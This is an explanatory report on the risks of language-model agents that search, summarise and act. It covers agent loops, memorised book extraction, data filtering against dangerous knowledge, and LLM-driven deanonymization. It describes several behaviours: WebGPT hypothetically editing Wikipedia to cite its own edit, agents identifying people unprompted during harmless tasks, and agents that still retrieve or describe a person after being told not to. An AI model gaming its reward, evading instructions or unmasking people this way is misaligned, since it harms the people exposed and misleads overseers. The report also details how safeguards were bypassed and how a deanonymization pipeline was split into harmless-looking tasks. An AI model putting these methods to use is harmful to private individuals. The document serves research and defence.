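# Risks of language models that can search, summarise and act on what they know

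## The parts of the system: trained-in knowledge, search, summary and action

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can answer a question or draft a letter, and a person then decides what to do with the result. Over the past five years, developers have connected these models to search engines, document stores, mailboxes and other software. A single system can now look something up, combine it with what the model learned in training, and carry out the next step without waiting for a person to decide.

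Trained-in knowledge, search, summary and action each carry some risk on their own. The text a model learns from includes dangerous and private material, and a search can find more of it. A summary can combine facts that revealed little separately. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A system with all four abilities is riskier than this list suggests because of how engineers combine them.

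### Training and trained-in knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections each have an adjustable strength, or weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with a broad stock of information. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of output people prefer. They also train refusals, in which the model declines requests it has been trained to treat as harmful.

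Trained-in knowledge is what the model can state or use from its training alone. It is stored in the model's weights, not in documents that someone could search, and it ends at the date when the developers collected their text. VentureBeat gave the early example of a writing assistant from You.com that still named Donald Trump as the current president during Joe Biden's term. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose training dated from the summer of 2020.

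### Context, retrieval and synthesis

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so new information can reach the model only through its context. The context is all the text the model receives before producing its next output, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved pages and the results of earlier steps. The surrounding software supplies this text afresh for each output, and the model cannot take into account anything the software leaves out.

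Retrieval means fetching outside text, by web search or from a document store, and placing it in the model's context. VentureBeat described an early system from the AI company DeepMind that ran a Google search and condensed the first 20 pages into six-sentence paragraphs. The model then picked the 50 most promising paragraphs and wrote four candidate answers from each, and an algorithm chose the best of the 200. DeepMind's researchers claimed that this improved accuracy by up to 30% on questions that a single paragraph could answer. The gains were smaller on questions that needed information from several places.

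Synthesis is the harder job of combining several pieces of information into a summary, inference or plan that none of them contained alone. The model usually also needs trained-in knowledge to see how the pieces relate.

A system can do all this and still be a text-only model, meaning a language model whose output goes to a person and is not executed by software.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

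A language model only produces text, but it can act through tool calls, which are structured outputs that software carries out. The developer gives the model a list of available actions and a fixed format for requesting them. When the model's output matches the format, the software performs the action, which might be sending a message, running code or changing a record.

An agent is a language model that makes tool calls in a loop, reads the results and decides what to do next. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, define it with a small equation: agent equals model plus harness. The harness is the code around the model. It builds the context, passes it to the model, checks the output for a tool call, carries the call out and adds the result to the context. Then it starts again, and it goes on until the model gives a final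 answer or reaches some limit that the developer set. No person has to take part in between. (Bengio and colleagues use the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model.)

One example is an assistant that can read a user's mailbox, search the web, summarise messages and send mail. On Friday the user asks it in one sentence to go through the week's messages about Tuesday's meeting in Leeds, find a suitable train and send the plan to her colleague Priya. At that point the context contains the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the request. The table shows the loop from there, with the assistant and the servers it runs on treated as one system.

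| Step | What the model produces | What enters the context | What leaves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to search the mailbox for this week's messages about Leeds | Nine senders and subject lines | Nothing |
| 2 | A call to open four of the messages | Their full text | Nothing |
| 3 | A call to search the web for trains that reach Leeds before nine on Tuesday | Search results and a timetable | The search query |
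| 4 | A summary of the messages with a travel plan | The summary itself | Nothing |
| 5 | A call to send the plan to Priya | A notice that the mail went out | The email |
| 6 | A closing reply | The reply itself | The reply, to the user |

At step 4, the model combines three pieces of information. A message from the organiser moved the start of the meeting from ten to nine, the timetable shows a train that arrives at 8.35, and the model's trained-in knowledge includes the fact that a traveller needs some minutes to get from the platform to an office. None of the three contains the advice to take that train. Another message mentions that a colleague will miss the meeting because of a hospital appointment, and the model leaves this out of the plan, as a tactful human assistant would.

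By step 5, most of the text in the context comes from sources other than the user, who wrote one sentence. Her four correspondents and a railway website supplied some of it, and the model wrote the summary. The search at step 3 also revealed to the search company roughly where she is going and when, so even looking something up sends information out.

### Why the combination is riskier than its parts

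Suppose that the model had missed the organiser's change and kept the old starting time of ten. It would then have searched for trains that arrive before ten, and found them. The summary would have agreed with the timetable, and Priya would have received a clear, well-written plan that made her an hour late. Every step after the mistake was correct for the input it had, which is exactly why nothing later in the loop would have looked wrong. A text-only model could make the same mistake in a summary, but the user would read that summary before anyone acted on it and would have a chance to notice. (People do act on bad advice without checking it, so how much safer text-only systems really are is open to debate.)

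Errors can build up over several steps. If each of five steps comes out right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five come out right only about 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). This figure isn't an estimate for any actual system, because real errors aren't independent and a loop can repair some of them, for instance when a later search result contradicts an earlier assumption. Bengio and colleagues report that simple errors can derail AI systems during projects with many steps. They also judge that agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which leaves people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

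Besides making errors, an assistant that can both read and send mail can disclose private information without anyone intending it. One careless sentence in the note to Priya could reveal a colleague's hospital appointment. This could happen only because the assistant can both read the mailbox, where it learned of the appointment, and send messages.

The number of routes from a source of text to an outlet grows faster than the number of tools. The assistant can read the mailbox and the web, and can send text out through search queries and emails, which makes four routes. Adding a calendar that it can read and a chat channel that it can post to raises the number to nine. Most of what travels along these routes is harmless, and the user wants it to travel. But a developer who checks the three sources and three outlets separately will not have checked any of the routes between them.

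Harmful behaviour in such a system can have three sources. The user may ask for something harmful, such as a profile of a private person pieced together from old messages and web pages. A third party may try to control the model by planting instructions in content it will read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. The model may also take a harmful step while doing an ordinary task, for example by forwarding a confidential attachment because the recipient would find it useful.

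The harness carries out a well-formed tool call the same way in all these cases, unless someone has built in a check. When the user means harm, researchers also want to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, such as ordinary web search. A system that only repeats what a search engine would have shown the same user gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

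### An early discussion of live web access

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by operating a text-based browser. At each turn, the software gave the model, a version of GPT-3, a written summary of the question and the current page. The model had to respond with a command from a short list, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage, and the software ignored any other output. A model with only pre-training could not use the browser because it did not know the command format, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations, most of them answering questions from a Reddit forum. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. When the model made things up, it had typically made a mistake in paraphrasing or combining what it had found.

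In a section on the risks of live web access, Nakano and colleagues described how a model that could fill in web forms could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite the edit as a reliable-looking reference. The model could learn to do this without a human demonstration. If it happened to try it during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, the training would probably reinforce the behaviour, because the reward depended on how good the answer and its references looked to a judge. The harm would come from the model pursuing its own task, since neither the user nor any outsider would have asked for a false reference.

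Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low. The system could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links, and its capabilities seemed to them far below what it would need to get around that limit. In its post about the system, OpenAI added that even these actions can have side-effects, and that the risks increase with capability. For later models, Nakano and colleagues proposed that the burden of proof for the safety of web access should rise with capability, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

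The judgement about WebGPT was based on its design and apparent ability, not on an experiment, and it seems sound for that system. It doesn't apply to the mailbox assistant, whose ordinary tools include sending mail, so it isn't limited to a short list of nearly harmless actions. The models developers now use are also far more capable than GPT-3.

### How widely organisations use agents in 2026

Agents are more common in large companies than in smaller ones. For *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 47% reported scaling chatbots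 across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents. Respondents were describing their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact levels.

The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow, which includes the mailbox assistant and much else. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts agents' tools into those for perception, reasoning and action, and notes that earlier research offers little evidence on how common each kind is. The mailbox example is still plausible, because *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of usage data from OpenAI's agent Codex, found people using a tool best known for programming to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. OpenAI's own staff, who can use Codex without limit, are not typical of other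 workplaces.

How closely people watch these systems varies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 69 deployed agents and found that 92.5% serve people rather than other software, which, according to the study, allows direct human oversight. Such oversight depends on whether the person sees a tool call before the harness carries it out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented the technical and safety features of deployed agents, and the AI Agent Index website grades 30 prominent ones by autonomy. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents are at levels 4 and 5, with limited human intervention. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 in design but move to levels 3 to 5 once companies deploy them.

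## What the model knows from training and what search adds

An agent at any level of autonomy starts a task with what its model learned in training. Most of this is general knowledge, such as what a virus is or roughly how far Leeds is from London. It builds up in the model's weights from what many training texts share, rather than from any single document. A model can learn even from small scraps of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from documents that were in English apart from the occasional French phrase.

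Search gives a model information that training left out, including recent events, private documents, obscure details and anything the developer removed on purpose. The model still needs knowledge from training to write the query and pick out the useful result. Developers and researchers have put a lot of work into keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, and a search tool could give models access to it again.

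### Passages that a model holds word for word

A model gains general knowledge from training and can also reproduce some of its training text verbatim. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model's weights hold a passage in some form, from extraction, where the passage appears in the output. People often confuse the two. Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, so they miss any memorised text that they fail to extract. To rule out coincidence, they usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or about 37 words.

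*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. In August and September 2025 the researchers tested four commercial models on thirteen books. From the first Harry Potter novel they recovered 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, with GPT-4.1. The settings differed from model to model, so these figures don't rank the models. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, while the other two produced it in response to a plain request.

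Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, although the researchers had mostly chosen books they knew another model had memorised heavily. A famous novel is also easier to recover, since the web has many copies and quotations of it. The results are much weaker evidence about a private letter that appeared once in the training data.

One failure shows the difference between general knowledge and memorisation. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and much the same events, but no passage matched the book for long enough to count as evidence of memorisation.

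Some higher figures are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text). Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled over output that could be about 100 times as long as the book, and that the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. The objection looks sound, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" will eventually turn up in any large amount of English prose. Cooper, who also co-led the study of commercial models, does accept the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

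### Knowledge behind a refusal

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter and refused to continue. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean the rest of the book is missing from its weights. The model sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

Refusal training has the same weakness when the knowledge is dangerous. It changes how the model responds to requests but leaves the knowledge that pre-training put into the weights largely intact. Rathi and Radford note that people can still extract this knowledge by fine-tuning the model or by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals.

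Researchers have therefore tried unlearning, which means training a finished model further to erase a topic from it. So far, this too has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and modest fine-tuning brings it back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check the model's inputs and outputs, but it has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain.

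### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

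The filter has two stages. First, a larger language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics, and software kept every training document that contained fewer than two of them. More than 90% of the training documents passed. A word list alone also catches harmless biology, so in the second stage a small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, estimated how likely each of the other documents was to contain unwanted content. It discarded those above a set threshold. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

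The researchers compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter used only the word list and dropped 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it also used the classifier and dropped only 4.96%.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that experts treat as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original set right, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary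 multiple-choice questions, but showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is little in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be harder than running more steps, and note that the question set and its documents cost over $200,000 to make.

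How well filtering works depends on what is being removed. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the unwanted content is precise. A scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model trained without them can't easily guess it, whereas being abusive or trying to help with a harmful request takes no specialised information. This hypothesis fits the results so far, and it suggests that filtering can limit a model's knowledge without improving its behaviour.

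### The same questions with the book open

Filtering training data limits what a model stores in its weights, but a model with a search tool also gets information through its context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. They prompted a language model to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without help but trivial with the abstract. The tested model received only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

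With the abstract in the context, the filtered models did well. The filter had removed particular facts, but it hadn't removed the ability to read, which the models had learned from the other nine-tenths of the data. Finding a stated answer in a short passage takes little more than that. (None of the models had refusal training, so the separate problem that retrieved pages can weaken refusals played no part.)

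This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had asked for questions that become trivial once the model has the abstract. The test also left out search. Each model received exactly the right abstract, so it didn't have to choose a query, reject a misleading page or combine two sources. The experiment therefore shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading dangerous material that someone gives it, but not that a filtered model could find the material by itself or make good use of it in a longer task.

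A second technique, circuit-breaking, closed part of the gap. It trains a finished model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to shift that activity in an unrelated direction on harmful text, which disrupts its processing of the harmful topic. This affects reading as well as recall, and filtered models with circuit-breaking failed to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

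The protection failed against an attacker who could also change the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, every model they tested failed, including those with both defences. Circuit-breaking alone was even more fragile, since harmless further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Combining the two defences therefore makes more sense for a model that stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues even see an advantage in the open-book result for such a model, because a developer could train it without the sensitive material and give only trusted users a database containing that material.

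### The objection from ordinary search

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues give a reason their own finding might be less important. A model that needs a search tool to get the dangerous information probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly.

This argument is convincing when the answer is on one page that is easy to find and read. The open-book questions are an example, since anyone with the abstract, expert or not, can answer them without a model. Similarly, recovering nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, much more than the price of the book.

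The objection is much weaker when the material takes work to find, understand and combine. For example, a beginner may want to know why an experiment keeps failing, and the explanation may be spread over five papers that use different names for the same thing. A search engine is of little use if the beginner doesn't know any of those names. A capable model can suggest the terms, read fifty papers in the time a person needs for one, explain them in plain language and point out where two of them contradict each other. The beginner could in principle do all of this with the same search tool, but the model may save them years of study.

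Filtering might still help here, because these harder tasks depend heavily on what a model learned in training. A model that has learned almost nothing about a field may fail to choose useful search terms or the more reliable of two papers. Rathi and Radford provide a little evidence for this. They trained models without medical text and asked them ordinary health questions. The models repeated medical words from the questions but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But these models were small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and were given only the question, without a page explaining the subject.

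So the open-book result is least informative in the cases where a searching model could give the most uplift. We can't conclude from it that filtering is pointless once a model can search, or from the footnote that search makes little difference.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results are a reason for caution, but they don't measure how much the models would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists studies that measure this among its priorities, along with shared filters for training data and unlearning that withstands retraining.

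### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already do some basic filtering of training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, also filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out large amounts of viral data.

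Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. Dropping a whole document discards a lot of harmless text, and document filters can miss a single revealing sentence in an article about something else. Their classifier labels each token, and training then either blanks out the unwanted ones or skips them when adjusting the weights. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than these.

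None of Rathi and Radford's main experiments tested retrieval. They raise the possibility that very capable models could learn what they need from a few examples supplied by a search tool. They argue that filtering training data would still be worthwhile, because a model that has to reason through a subject at length produces more text for other safeguards to check.

Researchers disagree about how filtering training data affects refusals. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that a model must see some hazardous material to refuse precisely, and proposes marking hazardous sentences during training instead of removing them. Rathi and Radford found that the effect depends on how tokens are filtered. After refusal training, models trained on text with the medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models. Models whose training had only skipped those tokens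 refused slightly less often than unfiltered ones. Neither kind refused ordinary questions notably more often. The two positions may be compatible. Rathi and Radford think their models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough to refuse all of medicine, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer who wants to allow most of virology and refuse a small part of it would need a model that can make finer distinctions.

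In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, but then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting model with about 1 billion parameters needed roughly 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. At about a tenth of that size, it needed only 3 times as much.

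The absolute amounts are small, though. The filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed one after 2.09 million, and fine-tuning eventually undid every method that Glarou and Jaggi tried. Both numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer specialist questions. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 300 million as a general figure for how long filtering lasts.

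Glarou and Jaggi didn't include retrieval in their main experiments either. Their method might do better than filtering on an open-book test, because it made the models worse at predicting medical articles that weren't used in the training. If it also made them worse at reading such articles, a retrieved medical page would be less useful to them, much as circuit-breaking made the abstracts less useful. Testing this would take a comparison like the one O'Brien and colleagues ran, ideally with questions that need more than one page to answer.

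## Combining scattered facts into new information

The open-book test gave each model a single abstract that contained the answer. Much of what people want to keep private has to be inferred from several facts that they published in different places and considered harmless.

### How harmless facts add up

A hypothetical forum user writes under a pseudonym. In one post she mentions her city, which has 200,000 residents. A year later she complains about her work as a vet, and later still she asks for advice on her beehives. If one resident in 2,000 is a vet, the first two facts narrow the candidates to 100 people. If one in 100 keeps bees, the third narrows them to one. This assumes that vets are no more likely than other residents to keep bees, but if they are, a few more posts would make up for it. None of these facts is sensitive, but anyone who combines them can link her name to everything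 she wrote under the pseudonym, perhaps including posts about her divorce or her drinking.

Scattered facts can be combined to identify the person behind an anonymous record, which researchers call re-identification or deanonymization. It takes few facts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. This is possible because people under 80 have about 58,000 possible combinations of birth date and gender, and most zip codes have fewer residents than that. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings could link nameless records in a Netflix dataset to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

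Most pseudonymous writers remained safe because an attacker needed either data organised in tables or a skilled investigator who could spend hours on one person. Few people were worth that much effort. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents remove the need for special skill. They repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 users, giving the agent only plain instructions and a few deliberately blurred ratings per person. With two ratings, GPT-5 identified the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original hand-built method in its stricter setting. Claude 4.5 was right only 53.3% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model.

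The researchers also gave an agent with web access 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, and confirmed the identities of 10 people. In one case the searches concerned a specialised profession, local institutions and a few venues. Only one person in public records fitted all of these clues, though no single clue was enough to identify them. The researchers had picked the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because the searches in them kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so one in four is not a typical success rate.

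### From guessing traits to finding names

Earlier work on language models covered only personal traits. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) studied how well models infer such traits from text they are given. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the study used 520 Reddit profiles labelled by hand for age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. The survey points out that people can make the same inferences, but more slowly.

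A list of traits may not be enough to identify a writer. Someone who knows only that the writer is one of 100 vets in a certain city still has to search elsewhere for a detail that distinguishes the writer from the others.

Lermen and colleagues automated the task of identifying people from their online posts. To avoid exposing anyone, they started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An agent then received the summary, searched the web and either named a person or abstained. It named the right person for 226 users and the wrong one for 25.

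Researchers judge such an attack by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of people with a findable match whom the attacker identifies correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, excluding abstentions, here 226 of 251, or 90%. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when the evidence is very strong, but this lowers recall.

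Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so an attacker could try 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. An investigator who spent three hours on each would need about 15 working years. Lermen and colleagues stress that their models rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the uplift comes mostly from the lower cost. This uplift is serious because high cost was the main protection for ordinary users.

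The agent did worse on two small Reddit groups. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people from a forum about software careers, with one wrong answer. Many of the career posts discussed generic topics and named no employers or projects.

All these people had identified themselves somewhere. A harder test used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had conducted with 125 scientists about their use of AI and published with some details redacted. The agent examined the 33 interviews in which scientists talked about their past research, and it named 11 of the scientists. Lermen and colleagues had to check the names by hand, since nobody has published the true identities. They judged nine correct and found contradictions in the other two, a precision of 82%.

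### The four stages

When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell which part of its work matters. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system with four fixed stages and tested it on a closed set of accounts. The system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

In the extract stage, a language model turns a user's posts into a short profile of facts such as jobs, places and interests. The search stage, which doesn't involve searching the web, converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and picks out the 100 accounts closest to the target. In the reason stage, one model chooses the most likely of these or rejects them all, and a more capable model checks the choice. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below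 a chosen threshold.

The table gives the recall for each method when the attacker sets the threshold for 90% or 99% precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning doubles recall at 90% precision and increases it tenfold at 99%. A similarity score can find people who resemble the target, but it is poor at distinguishing between two programmers of the same age in the same city. Telling them apart requires comparing the details and judging how unlikely two people would be to share them.

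Lermen and colleagues also tested how much easier people are to identify as they reveal more facts. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several communities, split each user's activity into two profiles by community, and had the system match the profiles. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had only one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

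### When few profiles have a match

Every profile in the tests so far had a match. Outside these tests, many people have left no public trace that would connect them to their pseudonym, and an attacker doesn't know in advance which people those are.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker runs the agent on 1,000 profiles, of which only 100 have a findable match. If the agent finds 67% of those matches, as it did on Hacker News, it names 67 people correctly. If it also names the wrong person for 7.4% of all profiles, as it did there (25 of 338), it gives 74 wrong names. Its precision falls from 90% to about 48% (67 of 141) because a smaller share of the profiles have a match, even though the agent is no worse than before.

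Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of profiles that have a match and R is recall. W is how often the attacker names the wrong person when there is a match, and F is how often it names anyone when there is no match. In the illustration π is 0.1, R is 0.67, and W and F are both 0.074.

The weak point of the illustration is F, which the Hacker News test couldn't measure because every user had a match. Even the ordinary error rate varied widely, from 3% of profiles in the career group to 20% among the academics. Precision would be about 71% if 3% were used in place of 7.4%, and about 25% if 20% were used.

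In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues measured F directly, using 5,000 Reddit users with a match and 5,000 without. Unlike the illustration, their analysis lets the attacker raise the threshold when the base rate is low. They calculated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the matches. This is compatible with the illustration, in which the attacker keeps the old threshold and gets mostly wrong names. Raising the threshold produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

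The 9% figure depends on an error rate too small for the test to measure. With one match in 10,000 profiles and 9% recall, the attacker gets an average of 0.09 correct names per 10,000 profiles. Precision of 90% then allows only 0.01 wrong names per 10,000 profiles, or one per million, and the test had only 5,000 unmatched users. The calculation works only if the system made no mistakes on those users, and even then the true error rate could plausibly be one in 2,000, which would put precision below 2%. Lermen and colleagues call their conclusion a conjecture, and it is more believable for less extreme cases, such as one match in ten.

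A later study, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), gives some idea of the real proportion. It ran agents on all 1,250 interviews in the Anthropic collection, which covers many professions besides science. A first pass gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but 60 of those answers named the dataset itself and three named businesses. In repeated runs, the same person kept coming up for 43 interviews (3.4%), though these matches are unconfirmed. Most of the people interviewed were therefore safe from this attack, at least with the fairly small model used for most of the work.

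Wrong answers do harm too. An employer or stalker who receives a confident but mistaken name may act on it and harm someone who has no connection with the original text.

### How much comes from the model's memory

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test users were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous, since the test users had chosen to link their accounts to their names. Removing those links doesn't change how openly the users had written. Recall on truly pseudonymous accounts may therefore be lower.

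The models may also have seen some of these users' posts in training. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't explain everything, because the results improved when the models reasoned for longer. This argument is weaker now that Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) have found, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, that longer reasoning also helps a model use faint memories. For Reddit accounts that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

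In their main experiment, the model received a single text and had to name its author without search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers and must have relied on what it learned in training about these people's other writing and research. The model also rated how familiar it was with each reviewer, given only the name. It identified none of the reviews by people with the lowest rating and 76% of those by people with the highest.

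The same model identified the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the community over the past year and 2% for users with none. This method would probably not identify the beekeeping vet, who posts now and then, but it might identify a prolific poster.

(*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* is a weaker piece of evidence on the same subject. The 2026 paper reports that models picked the author of an anonymous paper from five plausible experts 42% of the time, while human researchers managed 11%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the human result is strangely low and the gap probably flatters the models.)

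Wen and Li separated the effects of memory and search more directly. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview was based on. Without search, three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the people. With search, the five best configurations identified 47–48%. When the right name appeared anywhere in the search results, the agents identified the person 91% of the time, so the hard part on the open web was finding the right page.

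Success also depended on how much of a person's work was online in a distinctive form. On average, the configurations gave confident, correct answers for 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts. These people were all fairly public, so the overall figures would be too high for the general population.

### Why checks on single requests miss the harm

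Suppose someone asks an assistant to list the veterinary practices in a city, then to find the results of a local honey competition, and then to compare two lists of names. Checking each request separately would give no good reason to refuse any of them, because people make such requests every day for ordinary purposes and the harm comes only from combining the results.

In an earlier attack on the Anthropic interviews, described in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) split the job into tasks that looked harmless and linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. A model can't verify why someone wants to find a paper that matches a description. Lermen and colleagues also built their system from tasks that look harmless (summarising, searching and ranking), so they doubt that AI companies can block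 such misuse.

Models rarely refused even open requests to name an author. When Desai and colleagues asked who had written each text, the two Claude models refused most often, but for under 2% of documents.

An agent may identify someone even when the user doesn't want a name. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of artificial datasets and a harmless analysis task that didn't mention identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 still connected the anonymous record to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. A check on the user's intentions would find nothing wrong in these cases. An agent that works in someone's mailbox could make similar connections between private facts.

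Checking only the final answer can miss a name that the agent has already found. When Wen and Li instructed agents not to identify anyone, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it. In 58% of them the answer still described the person, sometimes closely enough for a reader to find the name with one more search.

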